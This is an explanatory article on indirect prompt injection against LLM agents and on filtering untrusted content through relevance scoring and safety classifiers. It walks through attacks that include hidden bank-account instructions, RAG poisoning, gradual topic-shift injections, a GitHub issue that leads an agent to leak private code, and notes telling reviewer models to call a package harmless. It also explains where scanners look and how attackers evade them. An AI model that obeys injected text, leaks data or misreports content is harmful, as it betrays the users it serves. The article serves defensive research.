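# Filtering untrusted content before it enters an LLM agent's context window

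## What an agent reads and how hostile text reaches it

An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, by calling tools and reading their results. Its context window is all the text it can read when it produces its next step. Some of that text comes from people with authority over the agent, above all its user. The rest is untrusted content, such as web pages, emails, files and messages from other agents. The writers of this content have no authority over the agent but may still try to steer it. Developers can train the model to resist these attempts, and they can also filter the content so that some of it never enters the context window.

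Suppose a small manufacturer has an assistant of this sort, and the bookkeeper asks it to summarise the month's supplier invoices. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens a dozen emails, and looks up two unfamiliar suppliers on the web. It also asks a second agent, which manages the purchase records, for a report on what the firm ordered. When the assistant starts the summary, its context window holds many pages of text, and the bookkeeper's request is one sentence of it.

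### One stream of text

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write a single step of such an agent as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

Here f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, and Tr_{t−1} is the trajectory, a list of every action so far and the resulting observation. M_t is memory that lasts from one task to the next. The model samples its next action, a_t, given the prompt, trajectory and memory, and the new observation then joins the list. So an email that the assistant opened at its third step is still there at its tenth, and a note about it, if saved to memory, can affect next month's invoices.

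The sources of this text are easy to sort in principle. Siu and colleagues separate users and system processes that have logged in from web pages, outside files and similar sources. But the model receives everything as one sequence of text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to the way applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to maintain the boundary between them. A developer can put markers around a web page, but the markers are also text, and training makes the model likely, but not certain, to respect them. The model also can't simply ignore every imperative in its data, because some are legitimate parts of a document, such as "Pay within thirty days" on an invoice.

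Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in content that the agent will read, in order to make it act against its user's wishes. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term; earlier work had assumed that the person typing to the model was the attacker. They showed the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, and found that writing on a web page could affect the model even when a human visitor could not see it. An attacker can plant the text where a search is likely to find it, or simply send it by email. The invoice assistant is open to both, and also to a third route, since the second agent may pass on something hostile that it read itself. (Whether a given sentence is an attack depends, as Siu and colleagues stress, on who wrote it and what the user asked for.)

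### Five stages from page to action

Suppose someone publishes a page about one of the two unfamiliar suppliers and, in a hidden line, asks AI assistants to give a different bank account for that supplier. Five things have to happen before the line does any damage, and different defences work at each step.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | Defences that work here |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The search tool returns the page as a candidate | Limits on which sites, mailboxes and agents a tool may query |
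| Ranked | The page gets a high relevance score, a number for how well it matches the query | The scoring method and the cut-off below which pages drop out |
| Admitted | The page passes the admission gate, the step that decides what enters the context window | Safety classifiers, which score text for signs of attack; provenance labels, which record who wrote it |
| Read | The model takes the hidden line for an instruction | Training and formatting that set data apart from instructions |
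| Acted on | The wrong account number appears in the summary, or a payment goes out | Limits on tools, confirmation by the user, checks of each action against the task |

Experiments that paste the hostile text into the context window skip the first three stages. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) included these stages in *Can It Reach the Generator?*. They planted attacks in Amazon product listings and ran a full shopping assistant over them. A search returned ten listings, a language model reordered them, and the same model then read the top five and recommended three products. When attacks added a fixed override to a listing, the extra words weakened the listing's match with the query. About 40% of the attacked listings dropped out at the search, and the attack got its product recommended in only about 15% of cases. Strings of odd tokens found by numerical optimisation succeeded less than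 2% of the time. The search stopped many attacks even though it wasn't designed as a security filter, but it did much less against attacks that kept to the subject of the query.

At the fourth stage the form in which a page arrives makes a difference. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 injections from real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected text in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1% when they received a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. Plain text throws away the markup that would show that a passage was hidden. (Full HTML also scored 1.1%, but there a fifth of the runs ended in an error, often because the page was too long for the model, so that figure flatters the format.)

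An agent that engages with hostile content does not always do what the attacker wants. *ANGLER* (2026), a test of web agents, measures the two separately. For injected pop-ups, it reports that agents engaged in 52.4% of cases and the attack succeeded in 17.1%. Many agents began to follow the attack and then stopped. Engagement is still risky, since it may lead the agent to more pages that the attacker controls.

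### Commands, false claims and mass-produced pages

The hidden line about the bank account is a command to the agent, and most research on indirect prompt injection deals with such commands. A filter can look for them because a sentence addressed to an AI assistant looks out of place on a supplier's website.

Another page might contain no command but falsely state that the supplier changed banks in March. An assistant that repeats the claim is still doing what the bookkeeper asked, and only checking the facts or the source's reputation would expose the problem. An attacker does not need to own a website to plant such a claim. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that between 16.7% and 23.4% of the URLs retrieved by three open-source systems that search the web and write reports were user-generated pages. The study counts an attack as successful if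 the finished report mentions the name the attacker planted. The distinction between false claims and injected commands is not sharp, because a command may tell the agent to misreport a document, as Greshake and colleagues foresaw.

Someone can also publish hundreds of bland, on-topic pages that all repeat the same misleading claim about the supplier. Together they crowd better pages out of the search results, and they look like independent confirmation to an agent that compares sources. Any one of them would pass inspection, so a filter that scores one page at a time has very little evidence against them.

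### How researchers measure filters

Five measures recur in this field. The examples are invented.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of cases in which the hostile text reaches the context window | The planted page gets in on 60 of 200 test runs: 30% |
| Attack success rate | Share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted | The summary gives the wrong account on 24 of the 200 runs: 12% |
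| True-positive rate | Share of hostile items that the filter flags | It flags 90 of 100 hostile emails: 90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that the filter flags | It flags 20 of 1,000 genuine invoices: 2% |
| AUROC | Chance that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless item; 0.5 is guessing | At 0.95, the hostile email gets the higher score in 95 of 100 random pairs |

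AUROC summarizes how well the classifier ranks messages across all possible cut-offs. A working filter uses only one, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that any cut-off catches most attacks while letting nearly all harmless mail through.

When hostile items are rare, a filter with a 2% false-positive rate can flag far more harmless items than hostile ones. If 10 emails in 10,000 are hostile, the filter in the table flags 9 of them along with about 200 harmless ones. Yin and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect with a classifier they had trained on their own attacks. When half the documents were attacks, about 3% of its flags were false alarms. With one attack for every nine clean documents, which is closer to what their shopping assistant would see, that share rose to between 25% and 34%. They attribute the rise to the changed ratio, but the ratio alone would raise the share to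 only about 20%, so the clean documents in the second test were probably somewhat harder to classify as well.

It is tempting to treat a drop in exposure as an equal drop in successful attacks. In the shopping experiment the two did fall together on average. With a keyword-based search, moving from the pasted-in set-up to the full pipeline cut mean exposure over seven attacks from 37.1% to 26.8%, and mean success from 28.5% to 21.4%. But the strongest attack, whose text tended to repeat the user's query, went the other way: its success rate rose from 44.5% to 48.0%, and with a search based on meaning from 54.5% to 59.0%. On 200 queries those rises come to seven and nine cases, which is not much to build on. Still, the fall that the average would predict did not happen, and an attacker is free to choose the attack that works. (All of this comes from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and one shop's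 listings.)

An attacker can also plant many pages, since getting one into the context window may be enough. If each of ten pages has an independent 10% chance of getting in, at least one will do so about 65% of the time. Halving the chance for each page lowers that figure only to about 40%.

For these reasons, measuring only exposure leaves open the main question of whether a filter reduces successful attacks. *SearchInject* (2026) proposes an admission rule for search results based partly on relevance, but its conclusion lists the reduction in downstream attack success among the things it has not established.

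### How common injections are on the public web

Three measurements published in 2026 offer some evidence, but they cover only commands. Each search started from phrases typical of injected instructions, so it would have missed false claims, which contain no such phrases.

Khodayari and colleagues made the most careful count of injections in web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their 3,963 search phrases produced 27,860 matches. After checks that included manual review, they kept 12,075 matches as real injections; the rest were tutorials, news articles and other harmless text. The injections were on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or roughly 8 pages in a million. Two further sources, which scan machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722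 pages and 2,042 hosts, but only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate prevalence.

Only 13 of the injections try to extract data. About 8,900 aim to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce junk. Around 4,100 try to protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse, 3,100 try to expose bots, and about 1,500 promote a product, a source or a person. An injection can fall into more than one category. Site operators themselves placed four-fifths of the Common Crawl cases, often in HTTP headers. An agent never sees those headers if its browsing tool passes on only the body of the page.

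The true number is certainly higher, because the search missed injections in images, in other languages and in unfamiliar wording, as well as pages behind a login and pages that show hostile text only to AI visitors. Agents also don't visit sites at random. The researchers found higher rates on job boards and shopping sites, including some popular ones, and a supplier search could well lead to a shopping site.

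The other two reports appeared in the same week of April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl, each containing 2 to 3 billion pages. It first matched phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge intent, then reviewed results by hand. It found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, search-engine promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of injections meant to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or several thousand.

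In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten cases from the security company Forcepoint, including a complete payment instruction for any agent with access to a payment account. He does not say how many pages the company searched, so the report shows that such text exists on live sites but not how common it is. He is also more inclined than Google to attribute injected text to attackers. One of his ten cases asks for a poem instead of an answer, which Google would probably have classed as a prank. He seems right that the harm depends on the agent's privileges. An assistant that can only summarise invoices can mislead the bookkeeper, but if it can also pay them, it can lose the firm's money.

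Together, the three describe text that is rare, mostly crude and heavily copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the cases that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. The danger is greater than the low success rate of these strings suggests. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test on 1,024 browsing tasks, injections in their original wording succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When an attacker could revise the wording in up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five agents. Few attackers outside a laboratory will get 64 attempts and learn the result of each, so these figures are probably closer to an upper limit than to the success rates to expect in practice.

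## How relevance scoring works and why hostile text on the right topic passes it

When the invoice assistant looks up an unfamiliar supplier, the search tool may find hundreds of pages. A relevance score determines which few, perhaps five, the assistant will read. Engineers developed these scores to find useful text, long before anyone worried that language models might follow instructions in web pages.

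### Four ways to score relevance

BM25, the oldest of the four methods in common use, counts shared words. For a query q and a document d, the score is

BM25(q, d) = Σ_t IDF(t) · f(t,d) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t,d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / L) )

IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

The sum runs over the words t in the query, and f(t,d) is the number of times t occurs in the document. N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain t, so a rare word such as the supplier's name counts for far more than "the". |d| is the length of the document and L is the average length. The constants k₁ and b are usually close to 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, a word that occurs once in a document of average length contributes its IDF. Three occurrences contribute 1.57 times the IDF, and more repetitions can never raise the contribution above 2.2 times the IDF.

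Embedding models compare meanings instead of words. The model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Phrases with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions, so a search for "bank details" can find a page that mentions only an "account number".

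An embedding model processes the query and the document separately, so a search engine can compute the document vectors in advance. A cross-encoder processes the two together and returns one relevance score for the pair. It can give a lower score to a page that names the right supplier but answers a different question. Because it has to run again for every pair, developers use it as a reranker, which reorders a short list produced by a faster method.

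The fourth method is to ask a general-purpose language model how relevant a passage is. *Illusions of Relevance* (Tamber and Lin, 2025) uses a common version, in which the model grades each passage from 0 to 3 on a scale taken from guidelines for human assessors. A 3 means the passage is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer, while a 2 allows an answer that is somewhat unclear or surrounded by other material.

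### Top k or a threshold

The developer still has to decide how many of the scored passages to admit. One rule keeps the k highest-scoring passages, where k is often five or ten. Another keeps every passage whose score reaches a threshold.

Keeping the top k passages limits how much the agent has to read, but it fills all k places even when few passages are relevant. If the web has only three legitimate pages about a small supplier, a planted page can enter the top five with a mediocre score. A score threshold would leave those places empty, but it doesn't limit the number of passages, so an attacker who has found wording that passes the threshold can get fifty pages through. Under top k, the same attacker gets at most k pages through, though these may displace every legitimate one.

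Thresholds are also awkward to set. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, and the same score can be high for one query and low for another. Cosine similarities run from −1 to 1, but many embedding models score nearly all pairs within a narrow band that differs between models. Some systems take the top k passages first and then drop any below a minimum score.

A smaller k reduces exposure. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile document for each question and varied k from 1 to 10. As k rose, the document entered the context window more often, and the attack generally succeeded more often. But with a smaller k, the agent also sees less legitimate evidence.

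### What a relevance filter removes

If a page about holiday cottages carries a hidden command to AI assistants, the page won't come up when the invoice assistant looks for a supplier of steel brackets. This helps because most injected text on the public web is on pages unrelated to any particular user's query.

Tamber and Lin inserted a query at the start of random passages to test how highly relevance scorers would rank unrelated text that contains the query. When the query appeared once, the passage reached the top five in less than 5% of cases with four of the five embedding models, and in 18% with the fifth. Repeating the query three times was much more effective, bringing passages into the top five in 34% to 47% of cases with the embedding models and in 43% to 61% with four rerankers. The technique rarely worked on the two language models that graded relevance. GPT-4o never gave such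 a passage a 2 or a 3, and the small model Llama-3.1 8B did so in at most about 2% of cases. An LLM grader is therefore clearly the best of these filters against off-topic text.

A relevance filter forces the attacker to write a page for each topic that users ask about, instead of spreading one piece of text over many sites. A language model can write these pages with little computation. Li and colleagues report that their attack method needed on average 9 model calls and about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) for each question, and that an older attack needed 3 calls and about 1,000 tokens.

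### Why on-topic text gets through

A relevance score measures how well a text matches a query. An attacker can usually guess the query well enough to write a matching text, because people who look up a supplier mostly want to know the same few things. Guessing is even easier with email, where an attacker who sends a manufacturer a false invoice can count on it matching a request about invoices. The score also doesn't measure what instructions the text contains. BM25 adds up scores for the query words that appear in the text, and cosine similarity compares the directions of the query and text embeddings. A cross-encoder or an LLM grader processes the whole text, including any commands, but its developers trained or prompted it to judge only whether the text fits the query.

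A page that answers the question is relevant even if it also contains a command, so its high relevance score is correct. The same is true of a page that contains no command but gives a false account number, and of a hostile message in a system that sends each agent the messages relevant to its task.

A small calculation shows how little an instruction lowers a passage's relevance score. In a passage that is 90% on-topic text and 10% instruction, the two parts might have similarities to the query of 0.82 and 0.05. If we represent the parts as perpendicular unit vectors, and the passage as their sum weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the passage's dot product with the query is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.743. Its length is √(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.906. Dividing the dot product by the length gives a score of 0.82, the same as the on-topic text would have alone.

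An ordinary weighted average would have given 0.74. The cosine doesn't fall because it ignores length and compares only direction, and a small component at right angles hardly turns the vector. The score drops noticeably only when the instruction takes up a large part of the passage:

| Share of the passage that is instruction | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.77 |
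| 50% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.14 |

BM25 behaves in much the same way. Words that are not in the query affect the score only by making the document longer. If an instruction makes a page of average length 10% longer, the contribution of each query word falls by at most 4%. Using a query word a second time raises its contribution by more than a third, so the attacker can easily make up the loss.

The calculation only illustrates the problem, because real embedding models don't build a passage's vector by adding up its parts in fixed proportions. To measure the problem, Tamber and Lin took the passage that a scorer ranked highest for a query and inserted one or two random sentences from unrelated passages at the start. They then added the altered copy to the collection, where it competed with the original.

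| Scorer | What counts as getting through | One unrelated sentence | Two unrelated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five embedding models | Rank in the top five | 33–66% | 16–39% |
| Four rerankers | Rank in the top five | 42–74% | 29–56% |
| Llama-3.1 8B as grader | Grade of 2 or 3 | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-4o as grader | Grade of 2 or 3 | 98% | 99% |

GPT-4o had rejected every random passage stuffed with the query, but it accepted nearly all of these. In 53% of cases, it gave the passage with one added sentence the top score of 3. Under a stricter reading of the guidelines, that passage would get a 2 because the answer now sits among other material, but a filter that drops passages graded 2 would discard a lot of useful text.

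The embedding models and rerankers were more sensitive to a second sentence. These passages are short, so two stray sentences can be a large part of one. This probably also explains why fixed overrides dropped out of the shopping search described earlier, because a product listing has little other text to dilute them. A long page gives an attacker more text to dilute the injected instructions. In *SearchInject*, with no defence in place, pages built around the query reached the top ten in 84.5% to 94.1% of cases, depending on the search method.

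More capable scorers were not reliably safer. Among the embedding models, the large version of BGE let 56% of the altered passages into the top five, compared with 34% for the base version. Fine-tuning the E5 model on relevance judgements raised its rate from 33% to 66%. In one family of rerankers, however, the large model let in fewer than the base model, 42% compared with 57%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the added sentences were random text, not commands. A current model might well detect a blatant command in a passage it is grading, but it would then be acting as a safety classifier, and its developers would have to ask for that judgement and test it separately.

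### Poisoned collections

Researchers first studied this weakness in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches passages from a collection and a language model answers from them. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for a successful attack. The retrieval condition is that the planted text ranks among the top k passages for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer when that text is in its context window.

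An attacker can meet the two conditions by joining two pieces of text. The first can be the question itself, which requires no knowledge of the search engine, and a language model can write the second. The relevance score therefore constrains only the first piece, which is the easier one to produce.

The attack succeeded about 90% of the time with five planted texts per question, in collections of millions of texts. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the success rate stayed above 90% when weaker language models wrote the misleading part. The attack also succeeded at least 70% of the time against more elaborate retrieval schemes. One of these, CRAG, already had a relevance check of sorts, since it uses a small model to assess search results.

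Zhang, Chen and colleagues later restricted the attacker to a single text per question in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) and still reported better results than existing attacks. But when Li and colleagues repeated the original attack on nine newer models, it succeeded much less often than the headline figure suggests. On queries from MS MARCO, another collection of real searches, it produced the attacker's answer in 49% to 59% of cases.

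Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows why five texts had helped so much. They adapted the attack to make the model refuse to answer, and on Natural Questions it succeeded in 34% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. When they added to the context window all the passages known to contain the right answer, success fell to between 4% and 12%. With k set to 5, five planted texts can take every place, and much of the attack's power seems to have come from the absence of anything to contradict them. This failure is specific to top-k selection, and it suggests that limiting how many passages one source may supply would have stopped much of the attack, at least until the attacker spread the texts over several sources.

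### Using an LLM as a relevance filter

Li and colleagues then tested directly whether a relevance filter stops an on-topic attack. Their own attack plants one document per question. The document describes an invented legal or safety risk related to the question's subject and gives the model no instructions. The model, trained to be careful, declines to answer. For a question about which brands of tea are safe, one such document described an investigation into contaminated tea.

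The filter used the context relevance measure from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems. After the search returned its top five passages, GPT-5.2 scored each one separately from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the query. The filter kept passages that scored at least 0.5, which corresponds roughly to "partially relevant". GPT-5.2 then answered the question from the remaining passages. The researchers used 200 questions from each of three collections. Before calculating the success rate, they removed questions the model could not answer even without an attack.

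The filter lowered the attack success rate from 76.3% to 71.3% on Natural Questions, from 68.5% to 66.7% on MS MARCO, and from 94.5% to 78.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two documents. The drop on MS MARCO is smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs of the attack (about 2 points). Only the drop on HotpotQA was substantial, and the attack still succeeded on most questions there.

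Li and colleagues explain that the attack optimises the document's relevance, so relevance can't separate it from honest evidence. The attacker had tuned each document against an ordinary embedding model, but the tuning also worked against this filter, a much more capable judge that they had never tested against. This is unsurprising, since both scorers measure relevance and the documents were relevant.

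Better search and reranking gave mixed results. The table shows exposure (here, ranking in the top five) followed by the attack success rate. GPT-5.2 again generated the answers.

| Search method | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 82.4% / 76.3% | 70.6% / 68.5% | 100% / 94.5% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | 95.4% / 84.3% | 90.8% / 86.9% | 100% / 98.5% |
| Embeddings, then BGE reranker | 85.2% / 77.8% | 57.5% / 54.9% | 96.9% / 70.8% |
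| Embeddings, then Qwen3 reranker | 98.1% / 89.8% | 66.7% / 64.7% | 98.5% / 75.4% |

Adding BM25 raised the attack success rate on all three collections, even on HotpotQA, where exposure was already total. The rerankers reduced exposure on MS MARCO but increased it on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA they left exposure almost unchanged, yet the attack succeeded less often, perhaps because they also brought in better legitimate passages. A developer who upgrades the search to improve quality could easily let in more hostile text.

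If similarity to the query is the wrong thing to measure, one could try to measure usefulness. Kim (2026), in *Entropic Context Shaping*, proposes a score for this, though for choosing helpful context and not as a defence against attacks. It defines the utility of a candidate text u, given the existing context C and the correct answer a*, as

U = log P(a* | C with u) − log P(a* | C) − λ|u|

The first two terms measure how much adding u changes the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, and the last term penalizes length. A passage that names the wrong city for a sporting event would get a negative score, even though it matches the question perfectly.

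A live system doesn't have the correct answer, so Kim instead asks the model whether the passage seems accurate given what it already knows. That is little help when the passage gives an obscure supplier's bank account. Results were uneven even when the method had the correct answers. In a test of picking out the relevant turns from long conversations, it scored 0.265 with one model and 0.020 with another, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while simple word matching scored 0.154. Word matching did much better at picking out whole conversations, scoring 0.649 against about 0.15 for the method.

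Scoring a page by its utility would not show whether it is safe. A page that gives the right answer and adds a command to forward the user's files would still count as useful, because it raises the probability of the right answer.

### Smaller pieces and gradual shifts

In the mixture calculation, the instruction scored 0.82 only because it shared a passage with on-topic text. On its own it would have scored 0.05, so a filter could catch it by scoring each sentence separately and dropping those unrelated to the query.

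This would catch a crude injection, but legitimate documents are full of sentences that score low on their own. "Pay within thirty days" has little to do with any particular supplier, and "It was founded in 1987" doesn't name what was founded. A filter strict enough to remove every off-topic instruction would also remove much of the document. A less strict version would look for places where the subject changes suddenly from one sentence to the next.

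Earlier injections tended to change the subject abruptly, for example from the land area of Jacksonville to a request for a coffee advertisement. *TopicAttack* (2025) shows that an attacker can make this change gradual. A language model writes an invented conversation to go between the document's own text and the injected instruction. Over five exchanges, the conversation moves from the document's subject to the instruction's.

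The researchers tested the gradual attack on 900 question-answering cases with three small open models. Without a defence, it succeeded in 88% to 99% of cases, while simply inserting the instruction succeeded in 54% to 71%. The difference was larger on two models trained with SecAlign, a method that teaches a model to ignore instructions in its data. On Qwen2-7B with SecAlign, five earlier attacks each succeeded in at most 1.4% of cases, while the gradual attack succeeded in 92%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 4.2% and 91%. But on Llama-3-8B with the same training, the gradual attack succeeded in only 0.4% of cases.

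The gradual change of subject may not be the only reason the attack works. The attack also pretends that the model has already finished the user's task, and it ends with a reminder to follow the new instruction. An earlier attack that used only the pretence had success rates of 85% to 97% on the undefended models, almost as high as the full version. Against StruQ, another training defence, the earlier attack succeeded 3%, 79% and 46% of the time on the three models, while the gradual attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on each. The gradual shift seems to matter most when training has made the model resist sudden instructions.

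These tests gave the model the hostile document directly, with no search or relevance filter, so they measure how the model responds to the text, not whether the text would reach it. A filter that looks for a sudden break in the text may not find one in such a document. But a filter that compares every sentence with the query could still give the final request a low score, because a coffee advertisement has nothing to do with the area of Jacksonville, however smoothly the text leads up to it. To pass that filter, the instruction itself has to be on the query's topic.

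### On-topic and off-topic instructions

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies injections along nine dimensions, one of which is topic. An off-topic instruction redirects the agent to a subject or activity unrelated to the user's task, while an on-topic instruction would make an unauthorised change to the information or actions that the task involves. Other dimensions include whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the text, and whether the instruction takes effect only under some condition.

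In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise an invoice. In the off-topic version, the attacker inserts an instruction to replace the summary with an advertisement for an unrelated product. In the on-topic version, the instruction is to report a lower total than the one on the invoice.

A filter that scores whole documents admits both the advertisement and the instruction about the total, because both are in the invoice the user asked about. Scoring each sentence separately might remove the advertisement, but it would keep the instruction, which is about what the user wants to know and may match the request better than most of the legitimate lines do. Chang and colleagues add that restricting an agent to a planned set of actions can block some off-topic requests, but a false total requires no extra action.

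They also classify six attacks that other researchers had demonstrated on real systems. One targeted an agent with access to a user's repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker posted an issue (a report of a problem) in a public repository and made it look ordinary. When the user asked the agent to deal with the issue, the injected instruction led the agent to collect information from the user's private repositories and publish it in the public one. A relevance score would not have stopped this attack, because the issue was exactly what the user had asked for.

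Chang and colleagues label the GitHub attack on-topic because it ran through the same workflow that the user had authorised. This fits poorly with their rules for automatic labelling by language models, under which a shared platform or tool is not enough to make an attack on-topic. Leaking private code is arguably a different activity from fixing a reported problem, even if both happen on GitHub. They also treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker asks for a transfer to another account that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. The human label was off-topic, but GPT-5.6-Luna chose on-topic. If people and models disagree about such cases even when they can see both the task and the attack, a similarity threshold is unlikely to separate them cleanly.

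The distinction also affects how far to trust published results. Chang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks (standard sets of test attacks) and found that they cover on-topic instructions unevenly. They included AgentPI partly because it mainly contains on-topic attacks and attacks that alter only content, which the other benchmarks represent less well. Two memory-poisoning benchmarks, Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo, plant text unrelated to what the user is doing at the time. AgentDojo, a widely used set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, contains both on-topic and off-topic attacks, in proportions that vary between its parts.

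Combinations of properties are even rarer. Pairing categories across the nine dimensions gives 144 possible pairs, and 19 of them (13%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. A large benchmark can still lack variety. For example, LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different attack texts based on four scenarios.

Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from the office part of AgentDojo and had a language model rewrite each one so that it was on-topic, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed only the content of the agent's actions or answer. GPT-5.6-Luna, with no added defence, resisted all 40 originals, but 7 of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded against it. Success rose from 0% to 45% on the older GPT-4o mini, and from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B. The rewriting changed three properties at once, and sometimes the user's task as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much of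 the increase is due to topic. It does show that a model can resist every attack in a standard set and still be vulnerable to rewritten versions of them.

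## How a separate safety classifier scores incoming text

A safety classifier checks text for commands, which a relevance score does not measure. In the invoice assistant, it would run after every search or mailbox call, and an email that scored too high would stay out of the context window.

### What separation protects against

The classifier has its own weights or list of rules, so a developer can retrain or replace it without changing the agent. It checks each text for one fixed property, such as whether it contains instructions to an AI system. It has no tools and returns only a score or a one-word label.

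The classifier can only return a verdict, which limits the harm when it fails. If a hostile email misleads it, the email goes on to the assistant, which may still resist it. The same email could lead an assistant with access to the firm's bank account to make a payment. Classifiers also usually assess each document separately, so an email the assistant opened earlier can't influence the verdict on a page it opens later.

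A classifier that is itself a language model may follow instructions in the text it is scoring. *Canary*, which describes a filter from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, illustrates the problem with an update to a software package. The update adds a script that runs during installation and a documentation note with instructions for automated reviewers to call the package harmless and leave the script out of their reports. An LLM classifier that follows these instructions will label the package harmless, as the attacker intended.

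Limiting a classifier to a narrow output makes it harder to manipulate. Canary's models are allowed to answer only "harmful" or "harmless", and the filter treats a missing or malformed answer as a failed check, so an attacker gains nothing by merely confusing a model or setting it to work on something else. The text has to make the model answer "harmless" and then also work on the agent, which is often a different model. Small classifiers that only sort text into classes don't follow instructions at all, but they can still give hostile text a low risk score if its wording is unfamiliar.

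### One scan, step by step

Suppose the assistant opens a 5,000-token email from a supplier that includes a long quoted thread. The system must first decide whether to scan the email and in what form. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), which predates the BrowseSafe++ test of browsing tasks, describes a scanner for web-browsing agents. Developers mark each tool that can return untrusted content, such as web pages, emails or calendar entries, but don't need to mark a tool like a calculator. Any call to a marked tool triggers a scan.

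Tools often return a summary along with the page. The summary may omit an injected line or may already have been influenced by it, so BrowseSafe removes any AI-written text and scans the raw content. For a web page, this is the HTML, including comments and hidden form fields.

The classifier needs to receive at least everything the agent will receive. If the agent receives raw HTML but the classifier receives only the visible text, the classifier will miss an instruction hidden in an HTML comment. Scanning more than the agent receives is safer, but the classifier may then block a page unnecessarily over a comment that the browsing tool would have removed.

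Next, the system cuts the text into windows. Prompt Guard 2, a family of small classifiers from Meta, can take in 512 tokens at a time, and *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. Scanning only one segment takes less compute. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, a version retrained for attacks on retrieval systems, keeps only the last 512 tokens when used to catch attacks that append text to a document. An attacker who knows this can put the text earlier in the document, outside the scanned segment.

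If the segments don't overlap, a cut may fall in the middle of an injected sentence, and neither half may look hostile. BrowseSafe accepts this risk and uses separate segments. With an overlap of o tokens between windows of w tokens, a text of N tokens needs

n = ⌈ (N − o) / (w − o) ⌉

windows. For the email, with w = 512 and o = 128, that comes to 13 windows instead of 10. In return, any passage of up to 128 tokens lies whole inside at least one window. Overlap does nothing against an attack whose parts sit far apart. Zhang and colleagues give the example of text in a page's footer that works together with code at the top, and they leave it to future research.

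The classifier then gives each window a score sᵢ, usually between 0 and 1. In an example in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a greeting scores 0.001 and a blatant override scores 1.000. The score of the whole document is the highest of its window scores, and the system flags the document if that score reaches a threshold τ:

S = max(s₁, …, sₙ), flag if S ≥ τ

BrowseSafe turns each segment's score into a yes or no and flags the page if any segment gets a yes. With a single threshold, this gives the same result as comparing the highest segment score with that threshold.

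An attacker could easily defeat the mean by adding harmless text around an instruction. If one window of the email contains an attack and scores 0.98 while the other twelve score 0.02, the mean is 0.09, well below any sensible threshold. A longer quoted thread would lower it further. Added text does not lower the maximum, as long as the attack's own window scores the same.

The price is more false positives on long documents, because every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless window has a probability p of reaching the threshold, and the windows are independent, a harmless document of n windows gets flagged with probability

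1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Length of document | Windows | False positives if p = 1% | False positives if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 tokens | 13 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 20,000 tokens | 52 | 41% | 5% |
| 80,000 tokens | 208 | 88% | 19% |

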